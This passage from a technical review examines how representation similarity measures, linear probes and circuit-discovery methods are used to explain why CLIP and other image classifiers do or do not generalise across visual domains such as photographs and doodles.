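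The choice of measure can also affect the conclusion. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note that popular measures, including CKA, often disagree on basic questions, such as whether deep networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. They propose judging measures by concrete tests. Kempf and colleagues used a second kernel to show that their result does not depend on the dot product, but both versions are forms of CKA.

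Another objection is that similar representations need not come from similar mechanisms. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) studies a close relative of CKA that correlates the distances between items in one system with those in another. The team described birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles as points in two dimensions and built two artificial systems, one that compares points by distance and one that compares them by angle. For birds and bicycles, distances and angles happened to agree, so the two systems received a high similarity score, which the team calls a mimic effect. For dogs and aeroplanes, the same systems received a low score, which the team calls a modulation effect. The team also found both effects in real neural recordings.

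In a single CLIP model, the layer described earlier, with separate blocks of neurons for photographs and sketches, would give a high CKA even though the two share no features. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* similarly concludes that standard alignment measures cannot distinguish networks with the same circuits from networks whose combined outputs only look the same.

Kempf and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they argue mainly from a low score. If the encoder responded to doodles and photographs of each class with the same activations, CKA would have to be high. A low score therefore means that the activations differ, though, as the shading example shows, not necessarily in the class features. The modulation effect is less of a concern for the comparison between domains, which all contain the same classes, than for the comparison between seen and unseen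 classes, which uses two different sets.

### What linear probes add

A linear probe is a linear model trained on a fixed network's activations to test whether a layer contains information about some property. Unlike CKA, a probe depends on direction, so one trained to recognise lions in photographs succeeds on doodles only if both domains represent lions along a similar direction. Such a probe would fail in the example with the coordinates reversed, even though CKA was 1.

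Probes are usually trained and tested on the same kind of images. Success on such a test does not show that the network learned the probed property or organised its representation around it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) demonstrated this with an untrained network whose weights were random. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the two hidden quantities behind each input almost perfectly. This is possible because, with enough random combinations of the input, some weighted sum of them will fit nearly any smooth property.

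The team then built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with people and animals in two visual styles. Each scene in either style comes from the same kind of list of positions, so one can train a probe on one style and test it on the other. They report three results for DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions:

- **Decoding within a style.** A probe explained 88% of the variation in the objects' positions. On an untrained copy of the network it explained 33%, or 66% with a better-tuned probe.
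- **Reverse prediction.** The positions explained only 18% of the variation in the network's representation, against 2% in the untrained copy.
- **Transfer between styles.** The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. In the untrained copy it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

An ordinary probe can decode position from the network's activity, but the reverse test shows that most of that activity varies with other things. The same is true of CLIP. On photographs of faces, the annotated attributes explained 19% of the variation in its representation, which is 28% of the maximum that any set of that many attributes could have explained.

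The transfer test is the most direct test of the sharing hypothesis. Kutluozen and colleagues report that training improves the correlation as much across styles as within one, and they consider this their strongest sign that the network has learned directions common to both. But the directions are only partly shared. Even after the team rescaled the probe's output to suit the new style, the probe explained only 16% of the variation when transferred one way and 31% the other way. They also subtracted each style's average beforehand, so this test, like CKA, ignores a constant domain vector. The result concerns positions in an image-only model, and object classes in CLIP may behave differently.

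Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy offers a sound defence of ordinary probes. In the team's own results, the trained DINOv3 beat its untrained copy by a wide margin even with the better-tuned probe, so much of the probe's success reflects learning.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and a linear readout picks up interference from other active concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with a million possible concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. The embedding of Kempf and colleagues' models has 1,024 dimensions, which would be enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one. A representation can therefore encode that a doodle shows a lion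 even if no linear probe can reliably extract this information.

For quickdraw, a useful experiment would be to train probes at each layer on photographs of the 15 test classes and test them on doodles of the same classes, in both the trained CLIP model and an untrained copy. Limiting the choice to those 15 classes would again keep the bias towards seen classes out of the result. High accuracy would show that the layer represents the classes along similar directions in photographs and doodles, but not whether CLIP's later layers use those directions. Testing that requires changing the activations of individual units and measuring the effect on the prediction.

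## Measuring shared circuits: attribution, node overlap and graph similarity

Kempf and colleagues estimated how much switching off each neuron in the image encoder would change the score for a class, then joined the most influential neurons into a circuit. They built a circuit for every class in every DomainNet domain so that they could check whether, for example, photographs and doodles of lions depend on the same neurons connected in the same way. They call this comparison mechanistic similarity.

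### The effect of one neuron

The indirect effect of a neuron is the change in the model's output when we set that neuron to another value and let the later layers compute as usual. Let $m_c(I)$ be the logit for class $c$ on image $I$, which in CLIP is the similarity between the image vector and the text vector for the class. If neuron $n$ has activation $a_n$ and we replace it with $a_n'$, the indirect effect is

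$$
\mathrm{IE}_n = m_c\big(I \mid \mathrm{do}(a_n=a_n')\big) - m_c(I).
$$

Kempf and colleagues set $a_n'=0$. If zeroing a neuron that responds to manes lowers the lion logit from 20 to 17, its indirect effect is $-3$.

Exact effects would require running the network once for every neuron on every image, so the team used an approximation called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the logit changes as the activation changes. The method takes the gradient at $N=10$ evenly spaced points between the replacement value and the real activation, and multiplies the average by the size of the change:

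$$
\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_n = (a_n'-a_n)\,\frac1N\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m_c}{\partial a_n}\bigg|_{a_n'+\frac kN(a_n-a_n')} .
$$

(The team's own formula has a sum in place of the average, which leaves the ranking of neurons unchanged.)

The intermediate points matter because networks saturate. Suppose the lion logit rises by 1 for each unit of a neuron's activation up to 0.9 and is flat beyond that. On an image where the activation is 2, the gradient is zero, so an estimate from that point alone would be zero, even though zeroing the neuron would lower the logit by 0.9. The ten points lie at activations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8. The gradient is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five, so the estimate is $-2\times0.5=-1$, close to the true change of $-0.9$.

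Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared the two kinds of estimate on GPT-2 small, a language model. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a different input. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, the single-gradient method found only useless circuits until it could keep 1,000 edges, while integrated gradients did not have this problem. On another task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while exact interventions quickly passed 0.8. Integrated gradients with ten steps is therefore a sensible choice, but it may still rank some important neurons too low.

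### What the baseline and the logit leave in

Setting a neuron to zero can put a network into a state that no real image produces. Senthil Kumar (2026) explains in *Circuit Condensation* that this confuses a component's importance with the unfamiliarity of the resulting input. The problem is milder in a ResNet, where many neurons output exactly zero on any given image.

A zero baseline also gives neurons credit for responding to the style. Suppose a neuron responds to white paper with an activation of 4 on every doodle. Zeroing it may change the lion logit a lot, which would put the neuron in the circuit for doodled lions. If the replacement value came from the same sheet of paper without the lion, the activation would stay at 4 and the effect would be zero. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use such a baseline in *Seeing Through Circuits*. They cut the object out of each image, fill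 the gap with another model, and take replacement activations from the result. A zero baseline probably adds more style neurons to the doodle circuits, which would make them look less like the circuits of other domains.

The choice of output also affects how neurons are ranked. If one neuron raises the logits of "lion" and "dog" by 2 each, and another raises only "lion" by 1, only the second helps the model choose between the two classes. Kempf and colleagues rank neurons by the lion logit alone, which puts the first neuron higher. Żukowska and colleagues use the difference between the logits of the target class and its competitors, which would give the first neuron an effect of zero.

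### From effects to a graph

In each layer, Kempf and colleagues keep the 10% of neurons with the largest effects as the nodes of the circuit. They estimate how much the neurons in earlier layers influence each node, using the same ten-step method with the node's activation in place of the logit. They then draw an edge to the node from each of the three most influential neurons.

Fixing the number of neurons and edges makes circuits easy to compare because they are all the same size, but it can also create differences between them. A doodle contains much less detail than a photograph and may depend on far fewer neurons. The 10% quota would then include neurons that hardly matter, and the selection among them could be almost random. Similarly, if a neuron has ten inputs of nearly equal strength, tiny differences decide which three edges the circuit includes.

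Kempf and colleagues do not report a test of faithfulness, which would show whether the chosen neurons are enough to produce the prediction. Żukowska and colleagues showed that such tests are practical for vision models, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They removed connections one at a time, as long as the logit difference barely changed, and then measured how well the remaining network classified images. They also used circuits to counter attacks in which somebody writes a misleading word on an object. They suppressed the activity associated with the attack in the relevant circuit, which made CLIP more likely to recognise the object correctly.

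### Node overlap

To compare the nodes of two circuits, Kempf and colleagues use the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$
J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.
$$

In a layer of 1,000 neurons, each circuit has 100 nodes. Two circuits with half their nodes in common share 50 of 150 distinct nodes, which gives an index of 0.33. Two random sets of 100 would share about 10 of 190, so the chance level is about 0.05.

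The team computed the index layer by layer and found that quickdraw shared the fewest neurons with the other domains. The gap was clearest for the 15 test classes, which the model had never seen as doodles. They do not report a baseline. A baseline of 0.05 would be very low, because even circuits for different classes should overlap more than random sets do. The overlap between different classes would be a better baseline, as with the SAE features.

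### A kernel for comparing wiring

Two circuits can contain the same neurons but connect them differently, and the Jaccard index would not register this. Kempf and colleagues therefore also use a method from Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues (2011), in *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels*, which compares graphs whose nodes have labels. It works as follows:

1. Combine each node's label with the sorted labels of its neighbours.
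2. Replace each combination with a new label, so that identical combinations get the same label in both graphs.
3. Count how often each label occurs in each graph.
4. Repeat with the new labels.

Let $\phi_h(G)$ be the list of label counts for graph $G$ after $h$ rounds, with $\phi_0$ for the original labels. The similarity adds up the matches from all rounds, then scales the total so that identical graphs score 1:

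$$
K_{ij}=\sum_h \phi_h(G_i)\cdot\phi_h(G_j),\qquad
\text{similarity}=\frac{K_{12}}{\sqrt{K_{11}K_{22}}} .
$$

Consider two circuits with the same four neurons. In one, neuron a feeds c and b feeds d. In the other, a feeds d and b feeds c. Their Jaccard index is 1. For the kernel, let each neuron's initial label be its name and its neighbours be its inputs:

| Neuron | Inputs in circuit 1 | Inputs in circuit 2 | Same label after one round? |
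|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | none | yes |
| b | none | none | yes |
| c | a | b | no |
| d | b | a | no |

All four original labels match, and two match after one round, for a total of 6. Comparing either circuit with itself gives 8, so the score is $6/8=0.75$. Each further round adds 2 matches out of 4. Kempf and colleagues use three rounds, which would give a score of $10/16\approx0.63$ here.

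This result depends on the initial labels. For example, the *weisfeiler_lehman_graph_hash* function in the graph library NetworkX labels each node with its number of connections if the user supplies no labels. Every neuron in the example has one connection, so all four would start with the same label and the circuits would score 1. Any two circuits of this shape would also score 1, even if they had no neurons in common.

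Kempf and colleagues don't state which initial labels they used, either in their paper or in the documentation of their code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *understanding-clip-ood*. They cite software other than NetworkX, so we can't infer their choice from NetworkX's default. But they describe the kernel as a way to capture structure that node overlap misses, which would make most sense if the labels identify the neurons.

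Even then, the scores are hard to interpret. Two circuits with exactly the same neurons score about 0.25 if no neuron has the same three inputs in both, because they match only on the original labels. If each connection in one circuit instead has an 80% chance of also being in the other, the score rises only to about 0.40. A neuron keeps its label through one round only if all three of its inputs match, which happens 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). Two rounds require 12 matching connections, which happens about 7% of the time, and the chance after three rounds is close to zero. The kernel therefore magnifies small differences in wiring, including any caused by errors in choosing the top three inputs.

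### The results

The table gives the average similarity between each domain's circuits and the other domains' circuits for the same class. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to the 330 training classes and the 15 test classes.

| Domain | All classes | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.278 |
| Photographs | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| Sketches | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.275 |
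| Paintings | 0.266 | 0.265 | 0.274 |
| Infographs | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Quickdraw | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.211 |

Quickdraw has the lowest similarity, at 0.218, while the other five domains average 0.268. That average includes their comparisons with quickdraw. If each domain's score is a plain average of its similarity to the other five, removing those comparisons raises the average to 0.28. Circuits for quickdraw's doodles would then be about a fifth less similar to the other domains' circuits than those circuits are to one another.

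Kempf and colleagues concluded from this and the low CKA scores for quickdraw that successful generalisation requires sufficiently shared representations in intermediate layers and sufficiently shared circuits. The circuit results are consistent with that claim but support it much less strongly than the wording suggests.

### One model and one failing domain

All the circuits come from one CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained once on neutral captions. The file names in the code's documentation show that its training data left out only the quickdraw doodles of the 15 test classes. The model had seen clipart, sketches and paintings of lions, for example, so the 15 classes called "unseen" were unseen only in the quickdraw domain.

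Quickdraw's similarity falls from 0.218 for seen classes to 0.211 for unseen ones, the direction the sharing hypothesis predicts, but a change this small could easily come from which classes happen to be in the test set. The figure for infographs rises by 0.012 between the same two columns, even though the training data included infographs of all 345 classes.

Low circuit sharing does not by itself mean low accuracy. The model correctly identified 46.2% of doodles from seen classes and 0.7% from unseen ones, yet the circuits for both were about equally unlike those of the other domains. The hypothesis can explain this, because a separate circuit for doodles would work for classes that the model trained on as doodles and fail for the rest. At most, low sharing could predict failure on combinations that are missing from the training data.

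Testing that prediction would require several domains with missing combinations, some on which the model succeeds and some on which it fails. Here there is only one, and the model fails on it. The other domains had nothing withheld, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't measure generalisation. We could use results from the other models Kempf and colleagues trained, each with the 15 classes withheld from a different domain. Those models reached 83% of their upper bound on paintings and 63% on sketches, but the circuits for paintings are slightly less similar to those of other domains (0.266, versus 0.273 for sketches). The evidence for a link between circuit similarity and generalisation therefore comes entirely from quickdraw.

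### Differences that come from the images

Quickdraw's circuits might stand out in almost any network, because its doodles leave neurons that respond to fur, colour or shading inactive. With zero as the baseline, a neuron's estimated effect is its activation multiplied by its average gradient, so a neuron that is inactive on an image has an estimated effect of zero and cannot enter the circuit. The early parts of the circuits for doodles will therefore differ from those for photographs, even if the network recognises both perfectly.

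As with CKA, the upper-bound model would be a useful comparison. An untrained network would be a second check, because any gap it shows between quickdraw and the other domains must come from the images or the method.

It is also unclear what a circuit for an unseen doodle represents. Żukowska and colleagues define a class circuit using only images that the model classifies correctly. By that standard, Kempf and colleagues' model has hardly any circuit for doodled lions, because it almost never recognises them. The neurons that Kempf's team found are those that most affect the lion logit on images where another class has a higher logit. The low similarity between these neurons and the circuit for photographs may be a result of the model's failure to recognise the lion rather than its cause.

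### How much circuits vary by chance

Even two circuits for the same class and domain would not be identical. Studies of language models have measured this variation by finding a circuit, changing the examples slightly and finding it again. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), redrawing the examples at random from the same dataset produced circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share roughly 70% of their edges.

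The highest similarity we could expect between domains is therefore well below 1. One could estimate it for CLIP by splitting the photographs of each class in half and comparing the two resulting circuits. The estimate would affect how we interpret Kempf and colleagues' results. If two sets of lion photographs scored 0.3, clipart, sketches and photographs would already share nearly everything the method can detect. If the two sets scored 0.9, even the domains on which CLIP generalises fairly well would have largely separate circuits, and "sufficient" sharing would mean rather little sharing.

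Random variation probably doesn't explain why quickdraw scores lowest. DomainNet has more than three times as many quickdraw images as clipart images, so the quickdraw circuits should be among the most stable, unless the team used only a few images per class.

The method used to find circuits also adds variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices, such as the output measure, the replacement values and the circuit size, in one language model on one task. At a fixed size, the circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits, so they carried real information, but a good part of their content depended on the analyst's choices. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that a modified method called CEAP gave more consistent circuits than integrated gradients across four random subsets of the data, with about the same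 faithfulness. It also reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. Templates change the form of the input, much as style does in images, so it may be normal for circuits to depend partly on form in networks that perform a task well.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers, including ResNet-50, using a method close to that of Kempf and colleagues, by scoring neurons and keeping the top fraction in each layer. They report that swapping a few images for equivalent ones can change the circuit unpredictably, and warn that a circuit found on photographs of crocodiles may work poorly on cartoon crocodiles. Kempf and colleagues would take poor performance on the cartoons as a sign that the network processes the two styles separately. Anani and colleagues instead think the method overfits to the particular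 images and includes neurons unrelated to crocodiles.

Their remedy is to delete images at random, find the circuit again, and repeat this many times. A neuron belongs to the final circuit only if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each image, its place in the circuit is guaranteed, with high confidence, against any

$$
r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor
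$$

additions, deletions or replacements of images. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.95$, for example, $r=5$. In the circuit for African crocodiles, this procedure kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. The resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual or altered images than ordinary ones, with up to 41% fewer neurons.

This favours Anani and colleagues' explanation for at least part of the problem. The network had not changed, so some of the apparent failure to transfer came from unstable neurons in the circuits. Applying the procedure to CLIP before comparing domains would show how much of quickdraw's low similarity remains.

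### Overlap and shared function

Under the sharing hypothesis, photographs and doodles use circuits that do the same job. Overlap is only indirect evidence of this, and Hanna and colleagues tested how good that evidence is. They found circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, then ran the model on each task with the circuit for another. If two tasks rely on the same mechanism, the circuit for one should be faithful on the other.

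Overlap correlated strongly with faithfulness, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Most of this correlation came from the extremes, because circuits with almost nothing in common do not work for each other's tasks and nearly identical ones do. Between the extremes, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. For example, the circuits for naming the country of a capital city and for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of a number task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

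Hanna and colleagues give two reasons why node overlap can mislead as a measure of how much two circuits share. First, overlap is symmetric, but a large circuit may contain what a small one needs while the small one lacks what the large one needs. Second, overlap counts every component equally, although a single connection can be essential. They suggest a graph measure that weights edges by importance. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, as Kempf and colleagues use it, does not weight edges this way.

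Low overlap can be just as misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that a circuit's components may change as a language model trains while the overall algorithm stays the same. It also cites Sun (2025), who found that models that apply consistent circuitry to different versions of an input generalise better to new combinations. Consistency may therefore be informative even though the exact list of components is not.

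A faithfulness test across domains would be fairly simple for CLIP. Researchers could take the circuit for photographs of cats, show the model a doodle of a cat, and replace all activations outside the circuit with those from doodles of other objects. If CLIP still recognises the cat, the circuit for photographs can also process doodles, regardless of how much it overlaps with the circuit for doodles. The test would have to use seen classes, because there is almost no correct behaviour to preserve on unseen ones.

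### Exchanging parts of circuits

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, went further by exchanging parts of circuits. They studied three generative vision-language models, which, unlike CLIP, answer questions in words. Each of their five tasks had an image version and a text version. In the counting task, for example, the model counted either the bananas in an image or the occurrences of the word "banana" in a list.

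The team found a circuit for each version, choosing the smallest that kept 80% of the model's performance, and divided it into three parts. These process the data (the image or list), the question, and the final position, where the model produces its answer. To measure overlap, they corrected the Jaccard index $J$ for the value $J_{\text{rand}}$ that random circuits of the same sizes would have:

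$$
J_{\text{norm}}=\frac{J-J_{\text{rand}}}{1-J_{\text{rand}}} .
$$

They then replaced one part of the image circuit with the matching part of the text circuit, and vice versa, and measured how well the combined circuit worked.

| Part of the circuit | Normalised overlap | Effect of exchanging it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | close to 0 | performance falls to the level of random components |
| Question | 12% | little loss |
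| Answer | 38% | little loss |

The components that process the question overlap by only 12% between images and text, yet each set can do the other's job. Random components could not, so the swap doesn't work with just any components. Overlap alone would have suggested that the models process the question separately for images and text. The components that process the data also overlap little, but these do have different functions. A low overlap score like quickdraw's could therefore mean that the components have different functions or that different components do the same job.

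Nikankin and colleagues also found that the models' representations of images became increasingly similar to those of the matching text in later layers, but too late for the remaining layers to make full use of the similarity. They therefore inserted image activations from a later layer into an earlier one, without further training. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about a third of the gap to the text tasks. Part of that gain could come from the extra computation or from choosing the layers that worked best, but doing the same with text produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases.

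Kempf and colleagues did not run a comparable experiment, which would vary the amount of sharing while keeping the training data and test images the same. Nikankin and colleagues' method would not transfer directly to the main models in Kempf and colleagues' study, because the layers of a ResNet-50 differ in size and activations from one often do not fit into another. Researchers could still exchange parts of circuits. For doodles of a seen class, they could keep the early layers of the doodle circuit and replace the later layers with those of the photograph circuit. Repeating this with the boundary at different depths would show where, if anywhere, the two kinds of processing become interchangeable. If they became interchangeable only in the last few layers, or not at all, that would be much stronger evidence of a separate pathway for doodles than a similarity of 0.218.

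## Does circuit similarity predict generalisation across many models?

Kempf and colleagues' circuits came from a single model that failed in a single domain, which is too little to show that circuit similarity and generalisation go together. A stronger test would take many models and check whether those with more similar circuits across familiar domains also do better in a new one. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ran such a test on 48 image classifiers. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data.)

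### The Circuit Alignment Score

For each class, the team finds one circuit in each of two domains. A graph kernel then gives every pair of circuits a similarity between 0 and 1. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in the first domain and the circuit for class $j$ in the second. With $c$ classes, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

$$
\mathrm{CAS}=\frac{S_{11}+S_{22}+\dots+S_{cc}}{c}-\frac{\text{sum of all other entries}}{c(c-1)} .
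$$

The first term is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. Consider two networks, with photographs of cats and dogs as the rows and sketches of cats and dogs as the columns:

$$
S_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad
S_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.7\\0.7&0.7\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Network A scores $0.75-0.25=0.5$, while network B scores $0.75-0.70=0.05$. In both networks, the circuits for photographs and sketches of the same animal have a similarity of 0.75. In network B, however, the circuit for photographed cats is nearly as similar to the one for sketched dogs as to the one for sketched cats. Its circuits must mostly share components used for any picture, such as edge detectors, which do not help to tell a cat from a dog.

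Kempf and colleagues' circuit similarity corresponds to the first term alone, so the two networks would score the same on it. The second term supplies the baseline that their comparison lacked.

### How the circuits are found

Banerjee and colleagues freeze the weights of networks pretrained on ImageNet. They insert adapters at three points in each network. Each adapter is a small two-layer network whose output is added to the activations at that point. They train only the adapters and a new classification layer.

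To find the circuit for a class, they set each adapter unit to zero in turn and measure how much the output for that class changes on images of the class. They keep the $K$ units per layer with the largest effects in either direction. They then zero each of these units and measure how the selected units in the next adapter change, which gives the edge weights. For vision transformers, the circuit also includes attention heads. They measure all these effects by intervening on the model, whereas Kempf and colleagues estimated them from gradients. Scoring the units alone takes 6,144 interventions per class for a ResNet-50.

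The team also checked how many units a circuit needs. On PACS, the circuit's accuracy rose steeply up to about 25 to 40 units per layer and then levelled off. Kempf and colleagues reported no such check.

The score is limited as evidence of sharing in two ways. In a ResNet-50, all three adapters are in the last stage, so the score doesn't cover earlier layers. The default kernel counts small tree-shaped patterns that two graphs have in common, and it is described as labelling each unit by its importance rather than its identity. A high score could therefore mean that two domains use similarly organised circuits rather than the same ones, as with a Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel that ignores the neurons' names.

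### Results on 48 networks

The 48 networks combine four architectures (a multilayer perceptron, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) with four training objectives and three regularisation settings. One objective is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training. The other three train the network to treat the training domains alike. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a classifier that could be improved for any single domain, CORAL matches the covariances of features across domains, and DANN is the adversarial method described earlier.

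The team used PACS, DomainNet and Office-Home, a benchmark with 65 classes in four domains. They left out one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and averaged the CAS over pairs of training domains. They then ranked the networks by this score and by accuracy on the left-out domain, and compared the two rankings. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

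| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on held-back images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

SVCCA and RSA are other ways to compare activations. The second row is the most useful comparison because anyone who trains a classifier already has this number. CAS beats it by about 0.15 on each benchmark, while CKA does worse.

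The DomainNet figure may be slightly too high. The correlations for its six domains average 0.76, and a separate analysis gives 0.725 before a correction for noise. Quickdraw has the lowest correlation, at 0.68. Some networks trained with IRM had similar scores on Quickdraw but differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. These discrepancies are all far too small to close the gap to CKA.

### What could produce the correlation

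The 48 networks are far from independent. They share four frozen backbones and four objectives, and the team trained each combination with the same random seed. On the plots, the ERM networks cluster at low scores and low accuracy, and the IRM networks at high scores and high accuracy. A measure that only detected the training objective would therefore predict accuracy well.

Banerjee and colleagues' further results weaken this objection. The score still ranked the architectures correctly when the objective was fixed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, and it ranked the combinations of objective and regularisation about as well when the architecture was fixed. Its ability to distinguish networks that differ only in small ways, such as their random starting weights, remains largely untested. The team expects such networks to be harder to tell apart.

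The ranking of the objectives is unusual, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM was about as good as the specialised methods on similar benchmarks. It is also unclear where the accuracies come from. Banerjee and colleagues say they measured them on the held-out domain, but in a footnote they attribute them to the repository of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark suite. They may only have used its code, but if they took published results, the scores and the accuracies would come from different networks.

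Tuning also raised the correlations somewhat. The team set $K$ to 30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, the values that gave the highest correlation with accuracy on the held-out domain. Someone with no data from the new domain could not choose $K$ this way. On PACS the correlation was 0.71 with 5 units per layer and 0.83 with either 16 or 164, so a poor choice would weaken the correlation somewhat but would usually leave CAS ahead of CKA.

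Random variation in the circuits is less of a concern here than in the study by Kempf and colleagues, because Banerjee and colleagues measured it. They split the images of one domain into parts, found a circuit for each part and compared the circuits. The average dissimilarity was 0.096 within a domain and 0.501 between domains on PACS, and 0.142 and 0.559 on DomainNet. Most of the difference between domains is therefore not random, but it may come from the images as much as from how the network processes them.

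The least expected result was that the score still correlated with accuracy when computed with only one training domain. The correlation was about 0.39 to 0.52, close to CKA's. With one domain, the first term compares each circuit with itself and is always 1, so the score depends only on how distinct the classes' circuits are and contains no information about sharing between domains. With all the training domains included, the correlation rose to the values in the table.

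The sharing hypothesis concerns the first term, same-class similarity, but CAS subtracts different-class similarity from it. A network with a same-class similarity of 0.9 and a different-class similarity of 0.6 therefore gets the same CAS, 0.3, as a network with 0.4 and 0.1. Banerjee and colleagues stress that the two terms measure different kinds of failure, but they report correlations only for the difference. Correlating each term with accuracy separately would show how much of the prediction comes from sharing within classes and how much from separation between them.

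### Is CKA a fair comparison?

Banerjee and colleagues describe their CKA baseline in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they compute it on graph embeddings of the circuits. In the appendix, they compute it on the activations of the network's penultimate layer. Only the second version tests activations. If the reported figures come from the first, they measure how well CKA works on a summary of the circuits, and they cannot support the team's claim that activation-based measures are applied to the wrong object.

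CKA needs the items in the two sets to correspond, but photographs and sketches have no natural pairing. Kempf and colleagues solved this by averaging over each class. Banerjee and colleagues do not explain their solution, even in the second version. They also use the conventional estimator, which overstates similarity when there are few items. This may be one reason their CKA values cluster between about 0.70 and 0.88.

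CAS also has an advantage unrelated to circuits, since it subtracts the similarity between different classes. A fairer comparison would apply the same subtraction to activations, by averaging the activations for each class in each domain, filling the matrix $S$ with the cosines between these averages, and using the CAS formula unchanged. If this version predicted accuracy as well as CAS, the subtraction rather than the circuits would explain CAS's predictive success.

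Other work suggests that activations can help predict generalisation without any circuit analysis. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) examined which networks pretrained on ImageNet would transfer best to other datasets. When several sets of weights are available for one architecture, it recommends the set whose activations for each class have the highest effective dimensionality on familiar data.

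### Changing the style gradually

In another experiment, Banerjee and colleagues controlled the distance between two domains by generating images with Stable Diffusion XL and two add-on sets of weights, one for art paintings and one for photographs. They kept the painting weight at 1 and raised the photograph weight from 0 to 2, which turned a painted dog into a photographic one while its pose and the composition stayed the same. At each step they trained the four architectures on the images and compared the circuits with those for the original paintings.

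CAS fell steadily as the images became more photographic, for every architecture and all three graph kernels tested. Its values for real domains follow a similar order. On PACS, CAS was highest between art paintings and photographs (0.62) and lowest between photographs and sketches (0.28). CKA, by contrast, was higher between photographs and sketches (0.77) than between art paintings and photographs (0.65).

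The score therefore responds to visual distance even when the content of the images stays the same. But the experiment changed the circuits only by changing the images, so it cannot show whether circuit sharing itself improves accuracy. The team also reports no accuracies for the intermediate styles.

### What the theory establishes

Banerjee and colleagues support the score with several theorems. They prove, for example, that if a network is perfectly accurate in every domain, its circuits for a class must overlap between any two domains. The proof uses an image that could occur in both domains, such as a painting so realistic that it might be a photograph. The network processes this image in the same way whichever domain it is assigned to, so the path the network uses for it belongs to both circuits.

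The theorem requires such images to exist for every class and every pair of domains. Photographs and sketches barely meet this condition. When the team measured how often the two were near neighbours in PACS, the overlap was close to zero. Without overlapping images, the conclusion can fail. For example, an encoder trained on every class in both styles could be perfectly accurate on both while using separate pathways for photographs and sketches. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the common part is not empty, so that part could be tiny.

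A second theorem concerns the number of domains. Suppose that, over all possible domains, one network's average score exceeds another's by $m$, and that the difference between them varies from domain to domain with variance $\sigma^2$. After averaging over $M$ randomly chosen domains, the probability of ranking the two networks in the wrong order is at most

$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}.
$$

With $m=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.15$, this bound is 0.75 for three domains and 0.45 for five, and it falls to 0.05 only at 45 domains. PACS provides three training domains and DomainNet provides five, and neither set is a random sample.

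More importantly, this theorem is about estimating the score and does not connect the score to accuracy. To make that connection, the team assumes that whenever one network is more accurate than another across domains, it also has the higher average score. They say they have not proved this and rely on the measured correlations instead. Taken literally, the assumption requires a rank correlation of 1, so 0.88 supports it only as an approximation. The claim that CAS recovers the true ranking of networks is therefore mainly empirical.

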